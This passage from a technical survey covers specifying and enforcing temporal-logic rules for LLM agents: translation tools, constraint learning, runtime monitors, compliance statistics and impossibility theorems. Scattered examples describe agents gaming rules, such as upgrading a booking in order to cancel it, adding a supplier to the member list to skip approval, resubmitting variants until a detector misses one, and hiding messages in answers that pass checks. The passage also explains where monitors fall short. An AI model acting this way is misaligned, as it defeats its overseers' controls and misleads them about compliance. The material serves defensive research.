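| Approve $m_1$, send $m_1$, send $m_2$ | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Approve $m_1$, send $m_2$ | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Approve $m_1$, approve $m_2$, send $m_1$, send $m_2$ | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The English sentence fits all three. A manager who tells the agent "yes, write to the supplier" may well mean a whole conversation, while the company's lawyer would probably want $C$. The company chooses $C$, which resembles one of Barke and Murali's rules, which requires each confirmation token to come from an earlier request and work only once.

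### Translation by language models

*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) is an early tool for translating sentences like this one. A language model returns a formula and a list that pairs phrases in the sentence with fragments of the formula. For $A$, one pair might be "without approval" and $\mathcal{U}\;\textit{approve}$. The user corrects, adds or deletes pairs, and the model translates the sentence again using the new list.

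Five experts supplied 36 sentences that they expected to be difficult. The tool translated 16 as the expert had intended at the first attempt, and 31 after users corrected some of the pairs. Some errors were crude. "Whenever a holds, b holds as well" became $\Box(a \land b)$, which requires both to hold all the time. Other errors were reasonable interpretations. "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps" became "b holds two steps later", but the expert had meant "b holds now or at the next step". At least nine of the sentences were ambiguous, and only the expert's own interpretation counted as correct.

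Translation involves getting the logic right and *grounding* each phrase, which means connecting it to a predicate that the logging software supports. English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, tested both in three simulated settings, including a warehouse where "drop off the long chair to the loading dock" has to become $\textit{deliver}(\textit{bench}, \textit{loading dock})$. The best translator of the logic, from Chen, Gandhi and colleagues' *NL2TL* (2023), was trained on sentences with placeholders such as "prop1" instead of real events. It got all the formulas right in these settings when the placeholders were already in place, but when the system also had to find the phrases and ground them, at most 60% of the formulas were correct.

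In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) kept the placeholders and made the logic harder. They generated random formulas with up to 80 symbols, used a program to turn them into stilted English, and had three language models paraphrase the results. They counted a translation as correct if exactly the same traces satisfied it and the original formula. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tested a specialised system on sentences that also required grounding.

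| Test | Input | Correct formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Cosler and colleagues | Difficult sentences with letters for events | 44%, or 86% after user corrections |
| English and colleagues | Sentences that need grounding | 46–60% for the best system |
| Bayat and colleagues | Paraphrased random formulas with placeholders | 69% for Claude Opus 4.7, 67% for GPT-5.5 |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | Sentences that need grounding | 28% |

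The tests differ too much to show a trend, and the two with grounding used models that are now old. The more useful result from *NeuroNL2LTL* is that at least two-thirds of the formulas that passed automatic checks were wrong. The checks tested whether a formula was well-formed, possible to satisfy and possible to violate. Of all outputs, 86% passed, but only 28% had the intended meaning.

Bayat and colleagues found that accuracy falls as formulas get larger. The company's rules are among the easier ones, since $A$ has 8 symbols and $B$ has 21. But the test also leaves out the main difficulty with the project rule, because each sentence started out as a formula and so has one correct translation. Even so, the English paraphrases were often wrong. The researchers reviewed those that no model had translated correctly and rewrote 29% of all paraphrases, which raised the average score by 9 to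 11 percentage points.

Newcomb and Ochoa started from real documents instead. They gave 15 requirements to six models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and judged five attempts at each requirement by hand. They concluded that such models are becoming viable assistants for engineers. One of their measures is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If two of five attempts are correct, this chance is 40% for one attempt and 90% for three, but the extra attempts help only someone who can recognise the correct formula.

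Another measure is the share of pairs of attempts that agree. If the five attempts split three to two, 4 of the 10 pairs agree. Such a low share would give the company an easy way to spot a sentence that may be ambiguous. A high share is less informative, because the model may make the same mistake every time.

### Drafts that people audit

In *SOTERIA*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) had a language model draft formulas from policy documents and tool descriptions in three domains, including airline and retail customer service. People then went through each policy clause by clause to check that every rule about changing data that could be enforced from the log of tool calls alone had at least one formula. This took a few hours per domain and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas.

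He and colleagues also report that they corrected wrong formulas and added missing ones while auditing their results. This suggests that some mistakes became visible only in actual runs, not from reading the policy and the formulas side by side. Their agents then complied with the specification in 100% of tasks. That figure measures compliance with the formulas, so it can't show that the formulas match the policy.

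*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) constrains the model more. The model writes a formula with placeholders, and a program replaces these with predicates from a fixed list. The formula is then translated back into English for a person to review. In Bayat and colleagues' system, a program does this translation with fixed grammatical rules, so the English follows the formula exactly.

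An exact translation can still hide the problem. $A$ translates to something like "contact does not happen until approve happens, or contact never happens". The manager who wrote the project rule would probably accept that without thinking about a second message. A concrete case is easier to judge, such as "You approved one message and the agent sent two. Is that acceptable?" *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that AI systems could find cases in which two candidate specifications differ. For short temporal formulas, a conventional program can do this without a language model, by searching for a trace that satisfies $A$ and violates $B$.

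Xiao and colleagues also check whether all the rules can be satisfied at once. This check detects the conflict between "always reply to clients by email" and "never send email", but misses the one between "reply within an hour" and "send nothing without approval". The agent can follow both rules in the second pair if somebody approves the reply in time, but has to break one if nobody does, as might happen on a Sunday evening.

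The audit should also record which policy rules have no formula. For a customer-service test, Xiao and colleagues built a library of 37 policy rules that a program can check from the names, arguments and order of tool calls. They left out rules that depend on facts in the customer database. Unless the company lists such rules separately, staff may assume that the formulas cover the whole policy.

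### Learning a formula from labelled runs

Staff who find it hard to state a rule may still recognise violations. In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (2018), Neider and Gavran describe an algorithm that takes traces labelled "acceptable" or "unacceptable" and finds a smallest formula that all the acceptable traces satisfy and all the unacceptable ones violate. For each formula size, the algorithm expresses the search as a set of conditions on yes-or-no variables and uses a program called a SAT solver to look for values that meet them. If no formula of that size fits, it tries the next size up.

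Suppose the company tries to teach it that the agent needs approval before it sends anything. Staff add examples whenever the result is wrong:

| New examples | Smallest formula that fits all examples so far | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable: approve, send. Unacceptable: send | $\textit{approve}$ | Every run must begin with an approval |
| Acceptable: search, approve, send | $\Diamond\,\textit{approve}$ or $\neg\textit{send}$ | The approval may come after the message, or the agent may send without approval if it does something else first |
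| Unacceptable: send, approve. Unacceptable: search, send | $\textit{search}\;\mathcal{U}\;\textit{approve}$ | The agent may only search before the approval |
| Acceptable: read, approve, send. Unacceptable: read, send | $\neg\textit{send}\;\mathcal{U}\;\textit{approve}$ | See below |

After seven examples, the formula is close to $A$ but still rejects a run in which the agent neither sends anything nor receives an approval. It also lets one approval cover any number of messages. No example contained two messages, so the algorithm had no evidence about this. Someone has to think of the case and label it, and a person who can do that could probably have told the engineer the rule.

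Finding the smallest formula becomes slow as the number of examples grows. Neider and Gavran's second algorithm learns short formulas from subsets of the examples and combines them in a decision tree. It can handle more data but doesn't guarantee the smallest formula.

A learned rule may also only memorise its examples. Xiao and colleagues extracted rules from recordings of attacks on AI agents, including the attackers' addresses and the unsafe actions. With GPT-4o as the agent, the attacks succeeded in 47.7% of cases without a defence and in 0.8% with the learned rules. The figure was 11.1% with rules that a language model had helped to derive from the task and environment specifications, without knowledge of the attacks. But the researchers tested the learned rules on the same recordings and warn that the result is only a diagnostic. For example, a rule that blocks one attacker's address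 won't stop that attacker from using another.

### Learning prohibitions from demonstrations

Companies usually have many records of employees doing their jobs properly and few of serious violations. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2018) therefore presents a method that learns rules from good runs alone. The more often the demonstrations satisfy a rule compared with random actions, the more weight the method gives it. If every demonstration satisfies a rule that random actions would satisfy in a fraction $q$ of runs, each demonstration multiplies the rule's weight by $1/q$. A rule that every possible run satisfies has $q = 1$, so it gains no weight.

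Suppose employees have demonstrated 100 research tasks and never started a cloud job. If random actions would avoid cloud jobs in half of all runs, the weight of the rule "never start a cloud job" grows by a factor of $2^{100}$. But the employees may have avoided cloud jobs because the jobs cost money and the tasks were small. Random behaviour is the wrong comparison for judging whether an action is forbidden, because people also avoid actions that are allowed but pointless.

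In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2020) assume that the reward is known and compare the demonstrations with how a person seeking the same reward would act without any prohibition. They then look for the prohibition that rules out as many of this person's likely runs as possible without ruling out any demonstration.

The result then depends on how useful a cloud job would have been. In the usual model, people mostly choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. If a cloud job is $d$ points better than the company's own computers, the odds that a person uses it are $e^d$ to 1:

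| Value of the cloud job, $d$ | Chance of using it in one task, if allowed | Chance that 100 tasks never use it, if allowed |
|---|---|---|
| −10 points | 0.005% | 99.5% |
| −5 points | 0.7% | 51% |
| 0 points | 50% | About 1 in $10^{30}$ |

If cloud jobs are forbidden and everybody obeys, the chance of seeing none is 100%. With $d = -10$, the 100 demonstrations are almost equally likely with or without a ban, so they provide almost no evidence of one. Now suppose that in three of the tasks a cloud job would have been 2 points better. An employee free to use one would decline all three times with a probability of only 0.17%. These three demonstrations raise the odds of a ban by a factor of about 590, while the other 97 hardly change them.

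To learn whether cloud jobs are forbidden, the company should therefore collect demonstrations of tasks that need a lot of computing, since more records of small tasks won't help. Kim and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. Constraint learning from a single task tends to forbid everything the expert didn't do, so they use demonstrations of a variety of tasks to get less restrictive constraints.

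The calculation also assumes that the employees knew about cloud jobs and could start them. If nobody had told them about cloud jobs, the data would look just like evidence of a ban. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Malik et al., 2021) uses a neural network to learn prohibitions, which makes the approach practical in environments with too many situations to list, but staff can no longer read the resulting rule and notice if it is nonsense.

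Learning a reward leads to a similar ambiguity. A reward that subtracts 10 points for a cloud job, one that subtracts 500 and an outright ban could all produce the same 100 demonstrations. They differ on a new task where a cloud job is worth 50 points, because only the agent with the 10-point penalty uses it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that most kinds of data can't identify the reward uniquely, even in unlimited quantities. Scobee and Sastry avoid part of this problem by assuming the reward is known, but if the assumed reward is wrong by a few points, their method can mistake a pointless action for a forbidden one.

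### Conditions that a neural network decides

Formula $C$ depends on whether an employee has approved a message. If staff approve messages by clicking a button, a program can look this up. If they write "fine by me" in a chat, a neural network has to infer from the conversation whether they approved the message. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* puts specifications that combine logic with such learned conditions at level 4.

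As Barke and Murali put it, language models have made predicates "cheap to evaluate but difficult to trust". This is partly because the meaning depends on context. For example, "Fine by me" may refer to the message or to a colleague's suggestion about lunch. A network can also violate the logical relations between predicates, such as by classifying the same message as both approved and refused. Barke and Murali know of no well-founded way to record such relations for predicates stated in ordinary language.

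Suppose a detector misses 2% of unapproved messages, and the company proves that the agent never sends a message that the detector flags. The rule the company wants is that the agent never sends an unapproved message. If the agent tries to send $K$ unapproved messages in a run, the proof supports only the weaker statement

$$P(\text{an unapproved message gets out}) \leq 0.02 \cdot \mathbb{E}[K].$$

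If the agent makes one such attempt in every thousand runs, the limit is 2 in 100,000, which may be acceptable. If it makes 35 attempts in a run and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one message gets out is 51%. The "never" in the formula therefore holds only with a probability that depends on how the agent behaves.

The 2% is an estimate. If it comes from 10 misses among 500 test messages, the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 3.6%. The estimate also applies only to messages like those in the test. A detector trained on polite business email may do much worse on a message in Polish or one that quotes an old approval.

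Which of a detector's errors are dangerous depends on where the condition it detects appears in the formula. In $\textit{contact}(m) \rightarrow \textit{approved}(m)$, the dangerous error for a detector of $\textit{approved}$ is classifying an unapproved message as approved, while for a detector of $\textit{contact}$ it is missing a contact, because the rule then doesn't apply. A single figure such as "98% accurate" doesn't show how many of the errors are the dangerous kind.

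The company can avoid the first problem by requiring staff to click a button. It may still need a network for rules such as "do not discuss prices with suppliers", where no list or label could show whether the rule has been broken.

### Testing a draft

Before it relies on formula $C$, the company writes down some traces and the verdict that each should get, ideally before anyone sees the formula:

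| Trace | Correct verdict | Mistake that it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends nothing and nobody approves anything | Pass | The formula requires an approval to occur |
| Approve $m_1$, send $m_1$, end of run | Pass | The formula requires something to happen after the last message |
| Approve $m_1$, send $m_1$, send $m_2$ | Fail | One approval covers later messages |
| Approve $m_1$, send $m_2$ | Fail | Approvals don't belong to particular messages |
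| Approve $m_1$, send $m_1$, send $m_1$ again | Fail | The agent can use an approval twice |

The first trace is worth including because an example rule in Xiao and colleagues would fail a similar test. The rule forbids refunds before approval and also requires an approval to occur, so a session with no refund and no approval violates it.

The second trace would reveal a mistake in $B$. Ordinary temporal logic assumes that runs go on forever, but a log ends. Xiao and colleagues use a version for finite logs, in which $\bigcirc$ requires a next step. $B$ would therefore reject every run that ends with an approved message, even though $B$ is correct for infinite runs.

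The list needs both traces that should satisfy the formula and traces that should violate it, because a formula that accepts everything or rejects everything would pass a list with only one kind. English and colleagues tested each translated formula on one trace of each kind. The formulas from their best system classified 71% to 81% of the traces of either kind correctly, but only 46% to 61% of the formulas classified both of their traces correctly. To check that its list is long enough, the company can change the formula slightly, for example by removing the condition that the agent may use an approval only once. If no verdict changes, the list needs another trace.

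A correct formula can also hold for the wrong reason. Formula $C$ is true of every run without a $\textit{contact}$ event, and logicians say that it holds *vacuously* in such runs. If the logging software records calendar invitations as "calendar update", the agent can invite outsiders without producing a $\textit{contact}$ event, and the company's report will show perfect compliance. The company can detect this problem by counting $\textit{contact}$ events. If a project involves daily correspondence with suppliers and the log of 1,000 runs contains no such event, the definition of the event is probably wrong. A proof of $C$ is likewise worthless if the mathematical description of the agent contains no possible run with a $\textit{contact}$ event.

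These tests use ordinary behaviour, so they can miss a problem that appears only when training rewards the agent for getting around the rule. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* warns that a proxy, an easily measured substitute for what people care about, may work well in normal situations and fail once a system optimises against it. The detector is such a proxy, and an agent could write many versions of an unapproved message and send the first one the detector lets through.

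The list of project members is also a proxy, and it identifies outsiders well as long as people join for ordinary reasons. An agent that earns more points for finishing quickly might find that it can add a supplier to the list and then write to them without approval. This wouldn't show up in the traces in the table, which contain only approvals and messages. The company runs a separate test in which it rewards a copy of the agent, in a closed environment, for reaching outsiders without approval. Staff read the successful runs and judge for themselves whether each contact was acceptable. After the first such test, the company makes the member list read-only for the agent and adds the run to its list of traces that must fail.

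## Enforcing a specification and proving compliance

The company has written and tested its rules, but it still needs a program that blocks forbidden actions before the agent takes them, and evidence that the program works.

### How a monitor checks an action

A *runtime monitor* is a program that watches events as they happen and blocks those that would break the specification. It runs between the language model and the tools. Each time the model proposes a tool call, the monitor goes through five steps:

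1. It holds the call back and translates it into an event from the vocabulary, such as $\textit{send}(c, r, x)$.
2. It looks up the predicates in the rules, such as whether the recipient is approved.
3. It adds the event to a provisional copy of the trace and tests every rule on the result.
4. If the event would break a rule for good, the monitor removes it from the copy and tells the model which rule was the problem. Otherwise the tool runs.
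5. It records the tool's result and checks any rules that depend on it.

Suppose the research agent has read a public statistics page and the confidential price list, and the responsible employee has approved one helper, instance 7. The monitor doesn't need to reread the whole log before each action. It can keep a short summary with the highest label read so far (2, for confidential), the unused approvals (only number 7), the number of running instances (1) and the agent's permissions. The agent then proposes six actions in a row:

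| Proposed action | What the monitor finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mail a quote to a client with clearance 1 | The quote has label 2, and nobody has released it | Block |
| Start helper 7 with permission to rent computers | The agent doesn't have this permission itself | Block |
| Start helper 7 with permission to read web pages | The approval is unused, the agent has the permission, and two instances are below the cap of five | Allow |
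| Start helper 7 again | The agent has already used this approval | Block |
| Write "small jobs don't need approval" in the notes | The notes may contain only table entries | Block |
| Mark the statistics site as "moved" | This is a permitted entry | Allow, in the confidential notes file |

After the third action, the monitor marks the approval as used and gives the helper label 2.

Some rules require a later action, which complicates step 3. If the agent must shut down every computer it rents, the trace breaks this rule from the moment of the rental until the shutdown. A monitor that blocked the rental for this reason would make renting impossible. So the test is whether the run can still end well. For a trace $\tau$, a proposed event $e$ and a rule $\varphi$,

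$$\text{allow } e \iff \text{there is a continuation } v \text{ such that } \tau\, e\, v \text{ satisfies } \varphi.$$

The continuation only has to be possible. The monitor would let the agent rent a computer that only an absent employee can shut down.

The monitor also has to finish handling one action before it checks the next. If four instances are running and two of them ask to start another at the same moment, each request is acceptable on its own, but a monitor that checks both before carrying out either would allow six instances.

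### Which rules a monitor can enforce

In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it can observe only the current run and its only response is to stop that run. Every such policy is a safety property in the formal-methods sense, so nothing that happens later can undo a violation. Xiao and colleagues adapt this idea by blocking individual tool calls instead of ending the run.

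The limit exists because the monitor can use only what has happened so far to determine whether to stop a run. It would never stop a forbidden run that looked acceptable at every step, and if it stopped a run that could still recover, it might cut off one that would have been acceptable.

The company's rules about sending, starting instances and modifying files are safety properties, but Rule 5, which limits the probability of a leak, is not.

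Blocking alone cannot enforce every safety property. Rule 6 requires everything to stop within 60 seconds of a breach. The log at second 61 shows whether this happened, but a monitor that only refuses tool calls can't stop a copy already running on another machine. To enforce this rule, the company needs a program that can switch machines off.

Noninterference raises a different problem, because a monitor can't check it from the log of a single run. In the attack with the shared page of twenty names, the monitor sees the agent delete ten of them. If the agent would have deleted the same names whatever the customer list contained, perhaps because they were misspelled, the deletions reveal nothing about the customers. To tell whether they are a leak, the monitor would need to know which names the agent would have deleted with a different customer list.

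The monitor can instead enforce the strict labelling rule, under which the agent changes nothing that outsiders can see after it has read a secret. This rule applies to each run separately, and it implies noninterference, because everything the agent does before reading its first secret depends only on public inputs, and afterwards outsiders see nothing new. This argument ignores timing and any secrets that the model learned in training. The rule also blocks harmless edits, such as correcting a typing error on the shared page after reading the customer list, because the monitor can't distinguish them from harmful ones.

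### Three enforcement systems

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which applies the continuation test almost literally. It translates the rules, the trace and the proposed call into one logical formula, then uses a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, to check whether a satisfying continuation exists. The call goes ahead only if the solver finds one, so the agent can't act if the solver runs out of time. Agent-C can also look up current data through read-only functions, for example to check whether a refund is going to the original payment method, which the trace alone may not show.

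When Agent-C rejects a call, the model has to write another. If the model's weights are public, Agent-C can go back to the start of the rejected call and generate a different one. With a hosted model, Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. In tests on a small model, the first method used up to 40% fewer input tokens.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complied before a call, it still complies after any call that Agent-C allows. The proof assumes that no other program changes the tools' data in the meantime. They also prove that every run that ends normally satisfies all the rules, including those that require a later action. If the model tries to finish before taking a required action, the run ends in a separate error state, which this theorem doesn't cover.

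ContrAgent, a system by Xiao and colleagues, uses a lighter check. After each event, it rewrites each rule to contain only what the agent still has to satisfy. For the rule "no message before approval", nothing is left once the approval arrives. Checks therefore don't get slower as a run goes on, and in one test they added 0.16 milliseconds per call. However, ContrAgent detects a permanent violation only when the remaining rule simplifies to "false", which can happen some steps after the violation has become unavoidable. The solver in Agent-C can in principle detect an unavoidable violation at once, but its calculation is harder.

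Soteria, by He and colleagues, adds a planning step in which the language model writes a flow chart of tool calls and conditions before the agent acts. A proof checker then tries to prove that every path through the chart obeys the rules and that none gets stuck. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and tries again, up to eight times. The agent then refers to the plan as it works, so it can find an alternative when the monitor blocks a call.

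The agent may depart from its plan, so the monitor is still needed. On 50 airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, 12 violations remained when the agent had checked plans but no monitor, and there were none with the monitor. Soteria also has a strict mode for high-stakes work, in which the agent can take only the steps in a fully verified plan.

The table compares each system with the same model working without enforcement. All the tests except the one on computer tasks involve customer service:

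| System, model and test | Runs that followed the rules | Tasks completed within the rules | Time or cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% | Not given |
| Agent-C, Qwen3-32B, retail | 38% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% | 333 s → 480 s, averaged over retail and airline |
| Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 82% → 100% | 52% → 88% | $0.32 → $0.80 |
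| Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6, computer tasks | 56% → 100% | 12% → 19% | $0.97 → $0.43 |
| ContrAgent, Gemini 2.5 Flash, seven kinds of service | 32% → 98% of forbidden tasks blocked | 91% → 90% of permitted tasks | 1.96 s, plus 0.14 s |

In these tests, enforcement rarely reduced the number of tasks completed within the rules. This measure favours enforcement because it counts a task as a failure if the agent finished it but broke a rule. He and colleagues also report the share of tasks the agent finished whether or not it broke a rule. For Opus 4.6, enforcement raised this share from 64% to 88% on airline tasks, so the plans did help there, but lowered it from 30% to 19% on computer tasks such as editing files. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller planning budget, the agent completed 50.8% of airline tasks with Soteria and 48.0% with an older rule-based monitor, a difference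 too small to show which is better.

Putting the rules in the model's prompt, or having another model enforce them, worked less well than ContrAgent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, Xiao and colleagues found that putting the rules in the prompt blocked 94% of forbidden tasks but reduced success on permitted ones from 91% to 64%. A second language model that judged each call blocked 98% of forbidden tasks but let the agent complete only 24% of permitted ones. The prompt did worst on tasks with ten or more rules, where the agent completed 18% of permitted tasks, whereas ContrAgent stayed at 77% or above.

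The differences are larger under attack. Kamath and colleagues wrote 17 retail scenarios in which a user tries to get something the policy forbids. Without enforcement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 24% of runs and completed the harmful task in 29%. With Agent-C, it always followed the policy and never completed the harmful task.

An agent can also comply with a formula while defeating its purpose. In an airline run that He and colleagues conducted without enforcement, the agent upgraded a booking to business class because business bookings can be cancelled, and then cancelled it. They call this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit, but their cancellation formula accepts any booking that an earlier lookup shows as business class. The monitor would apparently allow the cancellation if the agent upgraded the booking, looked it up again and made the other required check.

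None of the three monitors can make a language model do something. For example, one of Soteria's rules requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. The monitor can detect at the end that the agent hasn't done so, and ContrAgent reminds the agent of outstanding duties, but the model may still not act. Where possible, the company should have ordinary software carry out such duties. A timer, for instance, is a more reliable way to shut down a rented computer than an instruction to the agent.

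### What tests can show

Suppose the company runs the complete agent $n$ times and sees no violation. If each run had probability $p$ of a violation, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting it to 5% gives the usual upper limit at 95% confidence:

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A limit of one in a million therefore requires about 3 million runs without a failure. An airline task with Opus 4.6 and Soteria costs 80 cents per run, so 3 million runs would cost $2.4 million. If one run fails, the company needs about 4.7 million runs in total for the same limit. If the 17 attack scenarios without harm were a random sample of attacks, they would be compatible with a true harm rate of up to 16% by the same formula.

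The runs must also be independent and resemble real use. A million variations on one question about cold storage provide much less evidence than a million different tasks. When the supplier replaces the language model, the old runs no longer count, because they tested a different agent.

Testing has the advantage of covering the whole system, including parts that nobody thought to describe. For example, a test may reveal that a cloud job can open its own network connection, even if no rule or proof mentions such connections.

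### What a proof with a world model can show

A proof of rule 5 can show that the chance of a leak is low enough, provided that the world model is right.

Suppose the proof has no mistakes, and at each step the world model has at most a 0.0001 chance of being wrong in a way that matters, whatever happened before. The chance that it stays right for 10,000 steps is then at least

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37.$$

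So a proof that the agent never leaks a file would support only a 37% guarantee over that period. The agent may well be safer than that, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to a leak, but the proof doesn't show it. For a 99% guarantee over 10,000 steps, the error per step can be at most about one in a million.

The guarantee depends on the phrase "whatever happened before". If the company knows only that the model is wrong at each step in one run out of 10,000, the errors might fall in different runs at each step. Over 10,000 steps, every run could then contain exactly one error, and the guarantee would be useless.

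A shorter period helps, because the same error rate of 0.0001 per step leaves a 99% chance of no error over 100 steps. But over a hundred such periods in a row, that chance falls to 37%, unless the company checks the model against events between periods and stops when they disagree. To support the 0.0001 figure by testing alone, the company would have to compare about 30,000 independent predictions with what really happened and find no errors.

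### What a proof about the monitor can show

A proof about the monitor doesn't need a world model. Kamath and colleagues' guarantee for Agent-C, like Moon and Varshney's proof, holds whatever the language model proposes.

Enforcement by a monitor covers only the events that the monitor can observe. When Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on AI agents, 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed involved no harmful tool call. Some instead planted a false statement in the agent's answer to the user. In the other 18%, the attacker steered the agent into a call with ordinary-looking values, such as a recipient involved in the task.

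The proof also assumes the predicates are decided correctly, so it doesn't cover a neural network's errors in deciding them. The proof applies to a particular version of a program, so the company has to confirm that it is running that version. It can do this with the same fingerprints that protect the agent's own files.

### What the impossibility results rule out

Some published theorems appear to imply that none of this can work. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that reads a program and decides whether it may run. Each approval must come with a certificate, which is evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

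To adapt one of his examples, suppose the research agent submits a script that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and mails out the customer list if it finds one. The script is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians haven't settled that question, and running the script for a million steps without incident wouldn't show that the next step is safe.

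The script could run any other program in place of the search and send the list if that program ever stops. Approving all the safe scripts of this sort, and only those, would mean identifying every program that runs forever, which Alan Turing's work on the halting problem rules out. So no set of checkable rules can approve every safe program and no unsafe one. The answer varies with the kind of rule:

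| Rule | Can a gatekeeper eventually confirm every violation? | Can it eventually confirm every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes, by running the program | No |
| Publish the same thing whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Answer every request eventually | No | No |
| Any requirement, judged on the first $T$ steps only | Yes | Yes, but in the worst case this takes about as long as running the program for $T$ steps |

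A violation of the rule about secrets can be impossible to confirm. If one version of the program publishes three pages and then falls silent, an observer can't tell whether the fourth page is late or will never come. Adding more rules doesn't remove the problem, because any set of rules that makes no mistakes and takes up $n$ bits leaves out some compliant program of about $n$ bits.

Pérez-Acle notes that his theorems concern the worst case, so they give no probability of harm and don't imply that deployed agents fail. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, he found that these worst cases are adversarial, not typical. That is only partly reassuring, because an AI system trying to get past the gatekeeper could write such a program.

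Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, study the loop in which a language model repeatedly asks a computer to run programs. They call a program dangerous if it behaves exactly like some given dangerous program, even if its code is different. Their basic example is an agent that runs a tool on the user's input and, if the tool ever finishes, runs the dangerous program. With a suitable tool, no algorithm can predict for every input whether the agent will run the dangerous program. They also show that for any program that predicts whether agents are safe, there is an agent it always gets wrong. The construction closely resembles the one that defeats an automatic gate for self-improvement.

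These results rule out a method that gives the right answer for all agents or all inputs, but not a proof about one particular agent. Someone who reads the example agent's code can reject the agent immediately, because the code contains a request to run the dangerous program.

Real agents have limited memory and time, which makes the question computable. Franco and Gershenson report that it is then *PSPACE-complete*, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. The research agent's table of 50 sources alone can be in $3^{50}$ states, or about $7 \times 10^{23}$, which is too many to check one by one. A proof may still be short if the rule doesn't depend on those states, as when the monitor refuses an unlisted recipient regardless of what is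 in the table.

They also find that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Suppose one of the company's agents may read the customer list and write to a shared folder but can't send mail. Another can't open the list but mails the contents of the shared folder to clients. Neither can leak the list alone, but if the first copies it to the folder, the second will mail it out. This is a good reason to apply the rules to the combined trace of all agents and to let labels follow files between agents. The finding doesn't show that such a combined check is impossible.

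The best reply to all these results is that a checker can refuse some safe actions and still admit no unsafe ones. Pérez-Acle makes this precise by dividing programs into those the gatekeeper must admit, those it must refuse, and harmless ones it may refuse. The gatekeeper then needs a checkable list that contains everything in the "must admit" group and nothing in the "must refuse" group. The company's checker for saved scripts works this way and rejects the Goldbach script because it contains a command to send mail.

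Franco and Gershenson conclude that whitelists and certificates give only imperfect safety. They are right, but the company can choose whether to risk a whitelist so short that it blocks useful work or one so long that it allows something harmful.

A runtime monitor avoids much of the difficulty because it doesn't have to predict anything. It could let the Goldbach script search for years and block it only when it tried to send the list. This works for rules about recognisable events, but not for a rule such as "never start a program that behaves like this agent", because no algorithm can determine in general how a program will behave. The company's rule on self-copying avoids this problem because it depends on what a new program can access, which the monitor can check.

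### Criticisms of Guaranteed Safe AI

The theorems don't rule out useful proofs, but critics of Guaranteed Safe AI doubt that anyone can produce the inputs those proofs need. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by a co-author of the 2024 paper, answers the main objections, most of which come from Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*.

Dickson argues that proofs can only concern a simplified picture of the world. In his example, engineers could guarantee that the Perseverance Mars lander's software would run as designed, but not that the spacecraft would land safely or that no transistor would fail.

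A world model can be vague and still be correct. A prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is true at 20 degrees and at 49, and it may be enough for the proof. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a cautious backup system when they differ.

This is right about exactness, but whether the temperature really stays below 50 is still a question of fact, so the arithmetic about errors per step applies. Vagueness can also make a rule impossible to prove. A model in which any client might forward any email to a competitor very likely covers what really happens, but with that model the company can't prove rule 5 for an agent that sends confidential quotes.

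Dickson argues that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire body at the molecular level. According to the post, by contrast, checking each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells is enough to guarantee that it can't infect people. The check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, and a defence system built on this idea is, by the post's own account, beyond current capabilities.

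The computer scientist Tom Dietterich raised a similar objection to specifications, commenting that safety in an open world can't be proved because that would require perfect knowledge of one's own uncertainty. According to the post, however, a specification only has to identify the states a system must avoid, and sometimes even less is enough. In one design, a capable but untrusted controller runs a system such as a power grid for as long as a simple backup controller could still recover from its next steps. The proof then only has to cover a short time ahead.

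That would suit the research agent's notes, because staff can restore yesterday's version, but it doesn't help with email, which they can't unsend. According to the post, the whole approach is unsuitable for chatbots because natural language is too open-ended to specify. By that standard, the approach fits the research agent's tools much better than its reports.

Critics also worry that a clever system could hide messages in answers that pass every check. The post suggests proving that an answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, and this choice conveys at most one bit. This could work for a calculation but not for a market report, which can be written correctly in many ways.

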